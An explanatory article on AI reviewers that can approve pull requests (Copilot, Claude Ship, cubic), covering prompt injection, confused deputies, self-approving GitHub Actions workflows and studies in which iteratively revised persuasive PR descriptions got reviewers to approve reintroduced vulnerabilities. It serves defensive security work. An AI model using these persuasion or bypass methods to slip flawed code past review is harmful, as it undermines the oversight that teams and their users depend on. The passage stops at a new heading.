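# AI approval gates in software pipelines: how developers' trust in them is abused, and how to separate judgement from authority

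## From advisory comments to approvals that count

An AI gate is a point in a software pipeline where an AI system's output decides, or helps decide, whether work proceeds. For decades, developers have reviewed their colleagues' changes before they join the product, and automatic tests have blocked changes that break something. AI systems began reviewing changes in the mid-2020s, at first mostly to comment. In the second half of 2026, GitHub, the largest host of software projects, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, both released products that can also approve changes. Teams that use these products have a new weak point, because anyone who can mislead the AI system may be able to get harmful code past it.

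### How a change reaches the main branch

Developers keep a project's code in a repository, which stores every version of every file. A repository has branches, parallel copies that people can change separately, and the team builds its product from one of them, usually named "main". To change that branch, a developer edits the code on another branch and then opens a pull request (PR), a proposal to merge the edits into main that others can review first. The core of a PR is the diff, a line-by-line list of what the edits add and remove. The author also writes the PR text, which consists of a title, a description and a short message for each commit (a saved step in the work).

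Opening a pull request usually starts continuous integration (CI), a service that builds the changed code and runs the project's tests on it. Administrators can make the main branch a protected branch, which accepts only changes that meet set conditions. Common conditions are passing tests and a required approval, without which nobody can merge the change. Programs that act on a repository, such as a CI service or a review bot, identify themselves with an access token, a secret string that works like a password and carries a set of permissions. Anyone who can control what the program does can use those permissions without seeing the token.

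Code review is partly a quality check, since a second reader finds mistakes that the author missed. It is also a security control, and some of GitHub's rules make little sense otherwise. According to GitHub's documentation, authors cannot approve their own pull requests, and where a repository requires reviews from people with write or admin permission, approvals from anyone else don't count. Since November 2025, administrators have also been able to require approvals from named teams for chosen files and folders, which GitHub (2025) recommends for sensitive branches and critical code. Authors usually know their code better than any colleague, so barring them from approving it does little for quality. It does protect the project against an author who is dishonest or whose account someone has stolen, because the attacker then has to fool or recruit a second person.

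An AI reviewer is an AI system that inspects a pull request and comments on it, recommends a decision or submits an approval. Its verdict is the decision (approve, reject or request changes), not the explanation that comes with it. When this verdict can replace a second person's, an attacker may need to fool only software, and the attacker wrote much of what that software reads.

### Trust boundaries and prompt injection

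A trust boundary is the point where data or requests pass from a party with less authority to a component with more. For example, any visitor can type into a website's search box, and the site's code, which has access to the database, builds a query from that text. If the code inserts the text unchecked, a visitor can type a fragment of query language and the database will run it. Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) uses this flaw as an example of what an AI review can flag, and gives the standard fix, a parameterized query, which makes the database treat the search term purely as data.

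Prompt injection is the corresponding problem in AI systems. It occurs when an AI system follows an instruction in the material it reads, although the author of that material had no authority to instruct it. Suppose an outsider proposes a change to an open-source project and includes a comment in one of the changed files telling the AI reviewer to skip that file. The comment is part of the material under review, so if the reviewer obeys it, the outsider controls how their own change is reviewed.

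Language models take in instructions and data as one stream of text, so the database repair does not fully apply to them. Vendors instead try to detect injected instructions, which can arrive by many routes. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs commands and writes code toward a goal set in ordinary language. In the mode that lets it work with fewer interruptions, Anthropic scans files, web pages, command output and responses from outside tools for injected instructions before passing that content to the model.

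### Copilot's reviews gain force

Before September 2026, pull request reviews by Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, were advisory and did not count toward required approvals. Teams could ignore them, and a pull request that Copilot praised still needed a person's approval wherever the rules required one. GitHub's *Copilot code review now generally available* (2025) recommended Copilot for "basic reviews" that developers could act on while they waited for a human reviewer.

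On 1 September 2026 GitHub changed this. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* introduced two similarly named features, an approval assessment and an approval. Every Copilot review now includes the assessment, which states in the overview comment whether Copilot considers the pull request ready to approve. This assessment has no effect under the merge rules. If an administrator has enabled approvals, Copilot can also submit one that counts toward the repository's required approvals. The assessment and the approval may express the same judgement about the same diff, and only the administrator's setting determines whether that judgement can satisfy a merge rule.

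The feature is off by default. GitHub states in its documentation that Copilot ordinarily leaves a "Comment" review, which neither approves the change nor requests changes to it. Administrators control approvals at three levels:

- For a whole enterprise, they can leave approvals off or let each organization within it decide.
- For an organization, they can turn approvals on or off everywhere, enable them for particular repositories, or pass the choice to repository administrators.
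- For a single repository, they can turn approvals on or off and choose which file paths Copilot may approve.

The last setting allows a team to let Copilot approve documentation, say, while people keep the approval of login and payment code.

Pushing new commits cancels Copilot's approval, and the author must request another review to get a new one. Without such a rule, an attacker could win approval for a harmless version and add the harmful code afterwards. GitHub says the cancellation works "just like a human reviewer's", but for reviews in general, dismissal depends on a repository setting for stale reviews. The announcement does not make clear whether Copilot's approvals depend on the same setting, so a team that relies on the protection should test it.

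GitHub launched approvals as a public preview, meaning the feature could still change, on the Copilot Pro, Pro+, Max, Business and Enterprise plans. *Copilot code review* (2026), GitHub's notice of 6 November, announced no change in that status. It did introduce fields that let other software identify Copilot's reviews and comments, and a way for users to report an approval assessment they disagree with. Both are useful to a team that wants to know how often Copilot's verdicts are wrong, although the team would have to count the errors itself.

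Less than a week before the September approval announcement, GitHub (2026) extended automatic Copilot reviews to very large pull requests and to those written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. GitHub has never let human authors approve their own pull requests, but it did not say in the announcement whether Copilot may approve pull requests that Copilot wrote.

The value of a Copilot approval depends on what the reviewer catches, and the available figures come from GitHub itself. In December 2026 the company revised its review tiers so that several AI reviewers examine the same change independently. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports GitHub's estimates that the cheapest tier, Lite, caught 57% of issues in its tests, the middle tier 61% and the most thorough, Max, 67%. The median review cost $0.19 with Lite and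 $7.90 with Max. Lite's four reviewers decide by vote, so a bug that only one of them notices can go unreported. On a separate benchmark of 219 proposed changes from open-source projects, two models from different companies together caught 66.2% of critical bugs at a budget of $3 per review, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model arrangement.

An AI reviewer that finds two thirds of the problems is a good helper, but as the only approver it would let the remaining third through. These figures also appear to describe ordinary mistakes. An attacker who hides a flaw on purpose, and can try again after a rejection, is likely to get past the reviewer more often.

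### Claude and cubic

Anthropic moved in the same direction within the same year. In *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026), the company called review a bottleneck and said that its engineers were each producing 200% more code than a year earlier, while many pull requests were only skimmed. In response, it built Code Review, which uses several agents to examine each change. According to company figures reported by InfoQ (2026), the share of Anthropic's own pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The last figure shows that the tool seldom raised false alarms, but it does not measure how much the tool missed, which matters most once a reviewer can approve changes.

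At that stage Code Review had no authority to approve. Anthropic stated in the product's documentation that findings "don't approve or block your PR". In a training course, it told teams to set up branch protection that requires approval from a code owner, a person or team responsible for the changed files.

Claude Ship followed on 24 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes its three parts. Code Review still produces findings. PR Steward, in beta, repairs failed tests, resolves conflicts with other changes and responds to reviewers' comments, but it cannot approve or merge. Claude Approvals, also in beta, applies a policy file that the team writes in plain language and keeps in the repository. The policy can let Claude approve routine changes and send others to a person. Claude Approvals becomes active once the file is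 on a connected repository's default branch, and administrators can disable it. GitHub's auto-merge setting merges a pull request as soon as it meets every condition. Combined with a suitable policy, it can let a change enter the product with no person involved, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026), which cites Anthropic's documentation.

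Anthropic recommends that most customers begin in observe-only mode and warns that Ship may "miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues", according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*. It also cites figures from its own Claude Code team, where merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September while the share later reverted fell by more than 40%. The Tech Portal notes that nobody has independently checked these figures. Even if accurate, they are weak evidence about security. Claude's review was one layer of that team's process, so the figures cannot isolate its effect. A team also reverts a change only when somebody notices a problem, so a well-hidden backdoor would count as a success.

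Claude writes most of the team's code, and an agent commonly does the follow-up work on a pull request as well (Osmani, 2026, *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*). One company's models can therefore write a change, review it, repair it and approve it. If the agents share a blind spot, dividing the work among them gives less protection than dividing it among four separate people would.

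The smaller review service cubic can also submit a GitHub approval when it finds no issues in a pull request and judges it low-risk under the repository's policy. Its examples of suitable changes include documentation, tests and small configuration edits. Auto-approval is off by default, and a shadow mode lets a team try it before cubic submits any real approvals. All three vendors advertise AI approval for routine work or let customers limit it to such work. With cubic, the AI helps decide what counts as routine, so an attacker benefits from making a dangerous change look routine.

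### How widely teams use AI review

The best adoption figures come from GitHub itself. More than a million developers used Copilot code review in just over a month after its preview began in 2025, and by March 2026 it had completed more than 60 million reviews. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the platform and that over 12,000 organizations ran it automatically on every pull request. Copilot left comments in 71% of its reviews and none in the rest.

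These figures cover reviews made before Copilot's approvals could count. They show how many teams have an AI reviewer and could turn on approvals by changing their settings, but not how many have done so. Later figures will also need careful interpretation, because defaults affect them. In July 2026 GitHub began adding Copilot as an automatic reviewer whenever a customer enabled a separate product, Code Quality. It reversed this after customers objected that the choice should be theirs.

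Demand for approval by AI comes largely from the volume of code AI now writes. In a survey by the security company ArmorCode, reported by Help Net Security, 40% of 200 senior security and technology leaders named AI-generated code awaiting human review as their top software security challenge. ArmorCode sells products in this field, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but Anthropic gives the same reason for building its own reviewer.

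### Three places for an AI gate

Review before merging is the gate that controls the product most directly. A second gate comes earlier, when a coding agent turns a request into code. On GitHub, a developer can assign an issue (a written bug report or feature request) to Copilot, which writes the change and opens a pull request. The agent's response to the request then determines whether the code is written, and the request may contain text from people who are not allowed to change the project. GitHub applies its rule against self-approval here too, so the person who assigned the issue cannot give the required approval.

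The third gate, the action approver, is an AI system that decides whether a coding agent may run a command or obtain wider access while it works. Developers used to make this decision themselves. An action approver is now the default on several Claude Code plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*), and GitHub made a comparable option generally available on 26 October 2026, according to Thomas, in *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement*.

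## What an AI gate reads, decides and is allowed to do

In a hypothetical example, a company's website lets customers download their invoices. The service receives a file name, finds the file on the server's disk and sends it. Before opening the file, the service runs a path check that works out where the requested name leads and refuses any location outside the invoices folder, because the same disk holds passwords and configuration files.

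A contractor with write access to the repository opens a pull request that rewrites this check. Write access lets the contractor create branches and merge changes that meet the rules, which for main include one required approval. The PR text describes the edit as a tidy-up that speeds up downloads, but the new code checks the name as the customer typed it, before the server works out where it leads. Some names therefore pass the check and still lead outside the folder, a flaw called path traversal. The diff would be the same whether the contractor made an honest mistake or wanted the hole.

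### What goes in

The pull request contains the diff, including any code comments, and the PR text. The contractor controls all of this, although a coding agent may have drafted some of it. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' descriptions sometimes understate a change or claim edits that the code does not contain. Only 1.7% of the agents' pull requests were highly inconsistent in this way, so a description is usually a fair guide. A reviewer still has to check it against the diff, because it is an interested party's claim about the code.

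Opening the pull request also starts the AI reviewer. Some reviewers are specialized products that a team installs as a GitHub App, while others are general coding agents that run inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, according to *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026). Either way, the reviewer usually collects more than the diff. For example, the test agent in *SEVRA-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, has ten tools. Eight fetch material: the description and author, the changed files, the list of all files, the contents of any file, the commits, earlier reviews, other recent pull requests, and code search results. The other two post a comment and approve the change.

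Commercial products can draw on more sources. Copilot can use skill files, which hold a team's standards and instructions, and query outside systems such as issue trackers and documentation sites. GitHub makes these queries read-only, so a misled reviewer cannot use them to alter the issue tracker. The text they return may still have been written by someone the team has no reason to trust.

To judge the path check properly, a reviewer needs to read the function that turns names into disk locations and find the other code that relies on it. But each extra source adds text from another writer.

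| Input | Who can write it | What helps the model tell it from an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Diff | The author | Its format, and a label if the reviewer's software adds one |
| PR text | The author, or a coding agent working for the author | A label at most |
| Code comments | The author for new ones, past contributors for the rest | Comment symbols; they arrive inside the diff or file, usually without a label of their own |
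| Repository instruction files | Anyone who gets a change to them merged; also the author, if the reviewer loads them from the author's branch | Very little, since the model is supposed to follow these files |
| Earlier review threads | The author, colleagues, bots and, in public projects, outsiders | Names beside the comments, which reach the model as more text |
| Tool output | Whoever wrote the page, issue or file; for test logs, the author's code can choose what to print | A label marking it as tool output |
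| The project's own review prompt | Maintainers; also the author, if the prompt sits in a file on the author's branch | A high-priority label, although other text can imitate its style |

None of the entries in the last column is a guarantee. The model may recognize most of these inputs correctly most of the time, but nothing forces it to treat them differently.

The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, warns that instruction files steer every later run of a tool, and advises teams to review edits to them as strictly as edits to the build pipeline. The risk also depends on which branch the reviewer loads the file from. If it uses the copy on main, the contractor must get a change to the rules merged before it takes effect. If it uses the copy on the contractor's branch, one pull request can change both the path check and the standard for judging it.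 GitHub's announcement of skill files names the folder they belong in but not the branch that Copilot reads. A team can find out by adding a harmless formatting rule on a test branch and seeing whether the review applies it.

Review threads can also accumulate claims that favour the author. Since August 2026, GitHub has let people record a reason when they resolve one of Copilot's comments. If Copilot had warned about the path check, the contractor might have answered that another component already blocks dangerous names. A reviewer that reads earlier threads on its next pass would then find the question apparently settled, even if the answer was false.

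### Why labels do not create a boundary

The reviewer's software joins these inputs into one text and splits it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. It uses the same conversion for every source, so the word "approve" starts with the same numbers in the maintainers' prompt as in the contractor's code comment. The model's layers then repeatedly mix information between positions in the text, so the prompt and the contractor's text both influence the verdict through the same calculation.

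*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that hardware in conventional computers lets an operating system mark a region of memory as writable or executable, but never both. An attacker who writes data into a writable region therefore cannot run it as a program. Language models have no equivalent check because, as David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), inside a model there is "only ever 'next token'". David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection.

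Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove a version of this. They ask how well any detector could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking only at the model's internal numbers. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two sets of internal numbers are. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical. At 0.9, even the best detector would mislabel 5% of cases.

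The formula is standard statistics, and the argument depends on the premise that the two sets overlap. They clearly do at the first step, since both kinds of text use the same words. Pant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that the sets still overlap in later layers, where the model has taken labels and position into account. Their conclusion rules out only a perfect guarantee from inside the model, and the remaining error could in principle be very small. A small error is still a problem when attackers can search for it, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* points out that they can automate the search.

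Some experimental evidence supports the assumption. Developers use role tags to mark text as the system prompt, the user's message, tool output or the model's own reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether those tags determine how a model represents the text. The researchers put identical web text under different tags and trained simple classifiers to recognize the tag from the model's internal state. Since only the tags varied, the classifiers could not learn to rely on writing style.

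The researchers then tagged an entire ordinary conversation about gardening as user text. The passages that the model had originally written as reasoning still registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%, and as user text with only 2%, so their style outweighed the tag. This detailed test used one fairly small open model, gpt-oss-20b, but Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others. This suggests that an AI code reviewer may give text that sounds like a maintainer's instruction some of the weight of a real one, even when the text is labelled as an outsider's.

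*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters (markers around a block of text), role labels and written warnings useful engineering, but says they don't create a hard security boundary. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) explains that an attacker can forge the boundary when a model has to infer it from the same channel that carries the attacker's text.

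Researchers have been trying to make the labels stronger. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a formal measure of separation, and none of the models tested scored well. *LTBD* (2026) proposed putting four special markers around the trusted and untrusted regions and training only their embeddings. These markers should be harder to imitate for an author who can only type ordinary text. But the model still has to respond to them correctly, so they can reduce the chance of a successful injection but not rule it out.

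### From verdict to merge

Pant and colleagues exclude systems in which software outside the model decides what may happen. GitHub's branch protection is software of this kind, a deterministic rule engine that applies fixed merge rules to facts such as changed paths, author identity and test results. Wording in a code comment cannot make it count one approval as two. But if the rules accept an AI reviewer's approval as one of those facts, a comment that misleads the model can still help a change satisfy the rules.

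If the reviewer concludes that the new path check is fine, the model can only output text or request to use a tool. The surrounding software determines what happens next.

The output may become a comment on the pull request. The comment may influence the person who reads it, but it has no effect on the rule engine, and the required approval must still come from someone with the authority to give it. Copilot's approval assessment works this way.

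The AI's verdict may instead become a status check, a pass or fail result that a program attaches to a commit. Administrators can make a check mandatory, so that a failure blocks the merge. Where the rules also require a person's approval, an AI check can only make merging harder, because a pass does not replace that approval. In a repository that requires checks but no approvals, a pass from the AI may be the final requirement a change must meet before it can be merged.

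The third possibility is a formal approval, which Copilot can submit if an administrator has enabled it. The invoice service requires only one approval, so once Copilot approves, the contractor can merge without a second person taking part. If the repository required two approvals, someone else would still have to agree.

With auto-merge on, nobody needs to press the merge button, and the AI's approval may be the last condition a change has to meet. The test agent in *SEVRA-BENCH* has an approval tool that approves and merges in a single action. A person who notices a flaw a minute later would have to reverse a change that is already in the product.

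An attacker gains much more by fooling an AI reviewer that can merge code than by fooling one that only leaves comments for a careful colleague to check. A team can therefore reduce the damage from a bad verdict by changing the reviewer's settings, without improving the model.

### How a workflow can approve its author's change

One of these settings predates AI approvals. A GitHub Actions workflow is a file in the repository that lists commands to run when something happens, such as someone opening a pull request. GitHub gives each run an access token called GITHUB_TOKEN. If the token has permission to approve pull requests, a workflow can submit an approval under the automation's identity. GitHub's rule against self-approval does not stop this, because the approver and the author are different accounts.

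The author, however, may control the workflow. According to GitHub's documentation, anyone with write access to a repository can change the token's permissions by editing the workflow file. Palo Alto Networks' *Required reviews can be bypassed using GitHub Actions* describes how a user with write access can create a workflow that approves and merges that user's own pull request. The contractor could therefore meet the formal approval requirement for the change to the path check without having to fool an AI reviewer, or even have one.

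In January 2022, GitHub introduced a setting to control whether GitHub Actions can approve pull requests, and initially left approvals allowed to avoid breaking existing workflows (GitHub, 2022). In May, it extended the setting to cover creating pull requests and called it "Allow GitHub Actions to create and approve pull requests" (GitHub, 2022). The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) policy rule *actions_can_approve_pull_requests* rates the permission as a high-severity problem, although it still describes the older default. The setting is now off by default for new organizations, so administrators of older ones should check it themselves.

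Outsiders face another obstacle because they normally propose changes from a fork, their own copy of the project, and GitHub says that workflows from forks do not have access to secrets. For private repositories, administrators who let fork workflows run can keep the token read-only or give it write permission. Self-approval is therefore mainly a danger from insiders and from attackers who have taken over an insider's account, the cases that required approvals are supposed to cover.

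AI reviewers give teams a new reason to turn the permission on, because a reviewer that runs as a workflow with GITHUB_TOKEN needs it for its verdict to count as an approval. But other workflows in the repository could then use the permission too, including one that the contractor adds. A reviewer with its own GitHub App identity avoids this particular problem. For teams that need workflow approvals, Palo Alto Networks recommends requiring review from code owners or, failing that, at least two approvals.

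### Confused deputies and second keys

The self-approving workflow is an example of the confused deputy problem, which Hardy named in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) when describing an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could give its compiler the name of a file in which to write debugging information. The compiler also had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. One customer gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it with debugging output.

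The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own permission and the customer's. It had no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. Checking for forbidden file names would not have been a good fix, because the folder held other sensitive files and some users had legitimate reasons to write there. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable references that identify a file and grant access to it. The customer would then have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not give one they did not have.

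An AI reviewer that can approve changes is in a similar position. The administrators give it the authority to approve, and the contractor supplies much of the text that determines how it uses that authority. OWASP applies Hardy's term to review bots for this reason. But Tymshare could have given the compiler separate references for its two files, because the code handled them in separate operations. A reviewer has to combine the contractor's text with the maintainers' instructions to reach a verdict. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage the models can do.

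He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes a party's information, its privileges should drop to that party's. The contractor is not allowed to approve their own pull request, so a model that has read it should not be able to approve it either. A team that follows the rule can use AI reviewers for comments and warnings, but has to get its required approval elsewhere.

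The case for a second approver comes from a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder called separation of privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They argued that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people, organizations or programs can hold the keys. Then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. Their examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and the launch of nuclear weapons.

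In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson applied separation of duty, a principle from accounting, to software. A company divides a purchase into steps, such as authorizing the order, recording the delivery and authorizing payment, and assigns them to different people, so an employee who invents an order cannot also confirm that the goods arrived. Similarly, Clark and Wilson argued that a person who certifies a software procedure should not also be able to run it. They recognized that collusion can defeat the arrangement.

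Code review follows this pattern, with the author holding one key and the approver the other. Saltzer and Schroeder allowed programs to hold keys, so an AI approver is consistent with the principle as long as one deception cannot turn both keys. The self-approving workflow fails that test outright because the contractor operates the second key, and an AI reviewer fails it whenever the contractor's text can determine the verdict.

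### Three ways the path check gets through

If the flawed path check reaches main with an AI's approval, the team needs to know which of three things went wrong, because each needs a different fix.

The reviewer may have assessed the diff and wrongly concluded that the new check was as strict as the old one. Perhaps it never opened the function that works out which file a name points to, or it relied too heavily on the description, which called the change a tidy-up. *When AI Agrees Too Much* cites earlier findings that superficial variations can sway AI judges. More context or a better model can help, as can a test that checks that a request for a file outside the folder is refused.

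The reviewer may instead have followed an instruction in the material it read, such as a code comment, an instruction file or a web page. In that case, its verdict doesn't reflect an assessment of the path check. Making the reviewer better at finding bugs does little to prevent this. The team has to limit what untrusted text reaches the model, try to detect instructions in that text, and restrict what the reviewer can do if it follows one anyway.

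Misjudgement and redirection can look alike, because both may involve persuasive text. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a perfect division between instructions and data would have prevented the error. Such a division would stop a reviewer from obeying a comment that tells it to skip a file, but not from believing a false statement that the new check behaves like the old one, because that statement is data the reviewer is supposed to consider. Even a complete solution to prompt injection would therefore leave AI reviewers open to deception. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the general point that adversarial data can still mislead an agent that follows no outside instructions.

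The remaining possibility is that the verdict was sound but the merge rules gave it too much authority. Suppose the team had asked the reviewer only whether the change followed the style guide and fitted the surrounding code. The reviewer correctly answered yes, and the repository counted that answer as the one approval required for a change to a security check. A reviewer might also approve the change but note that it had not examined how the server resolves file names. The rule engine counts the approval and does not process the note. A better model would not fix either case, so the team has to change the rules, for instance by requiring a person's approval for any edit to the path check.

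The review's written explanation offers some evidence about which failure occurred, but it may not match what produced the verdict. Rerunning the review with one input removed is more informative. If the approval disappears whenever the team deletes a particular code comment, that comment affected the verdict, and its wording should show whether it contained an instruction or a false claim. The team should run each version several times, because the same model can give different verdicts on identical input.

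## How the author's description changes the verdict

In the invoice example, the contractor described the weakened path check as a tidy-up that speeds up downloads. The AI reviewer is supposed to read such descriptions, because a diff rarely shows why somebody made a change. This one contains no instructions to the reviewer. But if the reviewer would reject the diff on its own and approves it with the description attached, the description has changed the verdict.

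Psychologists call this the framing effect, in which people judge the same facts differently depending on how they are presented. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which women who read about the harm of skipping breast self-examination were far more likely to take it up than women who read an equivalent message about its benefits.

Framing leads to misjudgement, not prompt injection, so a filter that looks for smuggled instructions will find nothing to remove.

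### What a claim of safety does to detection

*When AI Agrees Too Much* measured the effect on single files before testing any pull requests. The researchers took files from open-source projects before and after developers fixed a known vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can exploit), which gave them 247 vulnerable files and 250 fixed ones. They asked six models whether each file was vulnerable, using five versions of the prompt, for a total of 14,910 queries. One version was neutral, two suggested weakly or strongly that the file had a flaw, and two suggested weakly or strongly that it had none.

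The table shows how often each model flagged a file as vulnerable.

| Model | Vulnerable files, neutral prompt | Vulnerable files, strong claim of safety | Fixed files, neutral prompt | Fixed files, strong claim of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
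| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

The other two columns show that GPT-4o-mini was a poor detector under both prompts. It called almost everything vulnerable under the neutral prompt, including the fixed files, and almost everything safe under the claim of safety. The first two columns alone would suggest that it was an excellent detector until one sentence changed its answers. Some alerts on fixed files did point to real, unrelated bugs (about a quarter of those the researchers checked by hand), but the neutral result is still poor. Most models also gave the wrong reason for most of their correct alerts.

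Claude Opus 4.5 held up best. Its detection rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, while its alerts on fixed files fell by 16.8 points. Sonnet 4.5 also lost more alerts on fixed files than on vulnerable ones. An attacker's code is always in the vulnerable group, so fewer alerts on fixed files don't help against an attack, though a team tired of false alarms might see the change as an improvement.

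The strength of the claim mattered too. The weaker suggestion of safety cut detection by 53.8 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 23.1 for GPT-4o-mini, but by less than two points for each of the other four models.

In this experiment the claim was in the prompt, alongside the task instructions, where a contractor normally cannot write. The results therefore show that the models are susceptible to the claim, but not that a pull request's author can exploit this susceptibility.

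Shahriar and colleagues found a similar pattern with eight other models, mostly newer ones. Their main test used 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and the repaired version of each. They varied three kinds of context, each with a reassuring and an alarming version: the author's reputation, the wording of the task or its consequences, and the result of an earlier check. The difference in detection between the two versions averaged 33.2% of the neutral level for wording, 23.5% for the earlier result and 18.4% for reputation.

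Here, too, the context mostly changed how often a model flagged code, whether or not it was vulnerable. When the detection rate moved by one percentage point, the false alarm rate moved by 0.994 points on average. Precision, the share of flagged code that was vulnerable, stayed between 49% and 55%. Half the test set was vulnerable, so a model flagging code at random would have scored about 50%.

Some of the effects were weak or went against the expected direction. The author's reputation made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the C and C++ code. GPT 5.2 caught slightly more flaws when the supposed author was a senior security engineer than when it was a junior developer. It also caught fewer when told that an earlier analysis had marked the code vulnerable than when told it had marked the code safe. Shahriar and colleagues argue that Claude's average effect was small because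 two opposing effects offset each other, with 12 verdicts changing in the expected direction and 15 in the other. Ordinary variation between runs could produce the same pattern, so I see no need for the more elaborate explanation.

It was easier to get a model to overlook flaws that require following values or the program's state than flaws with a recognizable pattern. The author's reputation shifted detection by an average of 17.0 points for the first kind and 8.6 for the second. The path check's flaw lies in the order of two steps, so it probably belongs to the first kind.

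### Stock claims and tailored arguments

To test what an author can achieve through a pull request, *When AI Agrees Too Much* moved the claims into the pull request's text and code comments. The researchers collected 33 past vulnerabilities from 20 open-source projects that used either Claude Code or CodeRabbit, a commercial review service. For each vulnerability, they submitted a change that undid the fix for review in a private copy of the project. Claude Code used each project's own review prompt and could search the project's history, which included the original fix, so the test gave the defence a fair chance. A review counted as approval if it recommended merging and raised no more than minor concerns.

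The researchers first ran a baseline without persuasion, in which the description and commit message named only the changed files. Claude Code rejected 16 of its 17 pull requests and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of its 16. In ten further reviews of each rejected pull request, Claude Code approved only 4% of the time and CodeRabbit 8%, so an attacker would gain little by resubmitting a pull request unchanged.

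Stock claims were no more effective. The researchers tried appeals to authority, assurances that the code was correct and misleading statements of purpose, alone and in combination. In 264 tests, only one rejection became an approval, and CodeRabbit then rejected that pull request in all five repeat reviews.

Sometimes the claims work against the attacker. Claude Code approved one harmful change in the baseline but rejected it when the text falsely presented it as a security protection, because the diff removed the protection the text promised. In another case, Claude Code noted that real security engineers would have no reason to state their credentials in code comments.

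Tailored text succeeded far more often. The researchers had a language model write arguments specific to each diff and in keeping with the project's guidelines. These first drafts won approval in 8 of 17 cases with Claude Code and 7 of 16 with CodeRabbit. When the reviewer rejected a draft, the model revised the text to answer the objections, up to ten times. All 17 Claude Code cases passed within four revisions, and 15 of the 16 CodeRabbit cases passed within ten. In total, the reviewers approved 32 of the 33 vulnerabilities, at an average cost of less than $2 per round.

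In one successful case, the description included a bogus mathematical proof that the change could not expose restricted data, and the reviewer gave the change 10 out of 10 for security. In the only unsuccessful case, the change called a function that runs text as program code, and CodeRabbit flagged that call every time, whatever the description claimed.

The researchers put each approved pull request through five more reviews. The approval held in 76% of the repeats with Claude Code and 66% with CodeRabbit, so these approvals were not flukes. The inconsistency that remains is little protection, because an attacker needs only one approval.

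The researchers also tested whether revision worked because of the feedback or because it allowed more attempts. For each of the 17 cases that had needed revision, they had the writing model generate ten new drafts without seeing any reviews. At least one draft was approved in seven cases, but none of those approvals held up in all five repeats. Answering the reviewer's objections was clearly more effective than trying again without feedback.

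The success rate of 32 out of 33 may not hold generally. In the Claude Code tests, the same model wrote the arguments and judged them, which may have helped the attacker. The researchers tested only two review products, and they caution that the results may not carry over to other tools or model configurations.

Stock claims sometimes work. Shahriar and colleagues built a simulated review tool and gave it one fixed set of misleading PR text, written without knowing which model would read it. The text implied a reputable author, mentioned the downsides of false alarms and listed checks the code had supposedly passed. They counted an attack as successful when a model flagged the code alone but called it safe with this text attached. The attack succeeded in 97.2% of cases against LLaMA 3.3, 45.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.1% against GPT 5.2 and 15.8% against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

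The highest figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the models' alerts were barely more accurate than chance to begin with. Some verdicts may also have changed because text was added to a baseline that had no PR text, or because of ordinary variation between runs. Still, the ranking fits the pipeline results in that generic reassurance works well on weak reviewers and poorly on strong ones.

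The remark about false alarms on its own changed about 90% of the relevant verdicts for two of the models. Fact-checking the description would not have prevented this, because the remark was true and made no claim about the code.

### Claims that the reviewer cannot check

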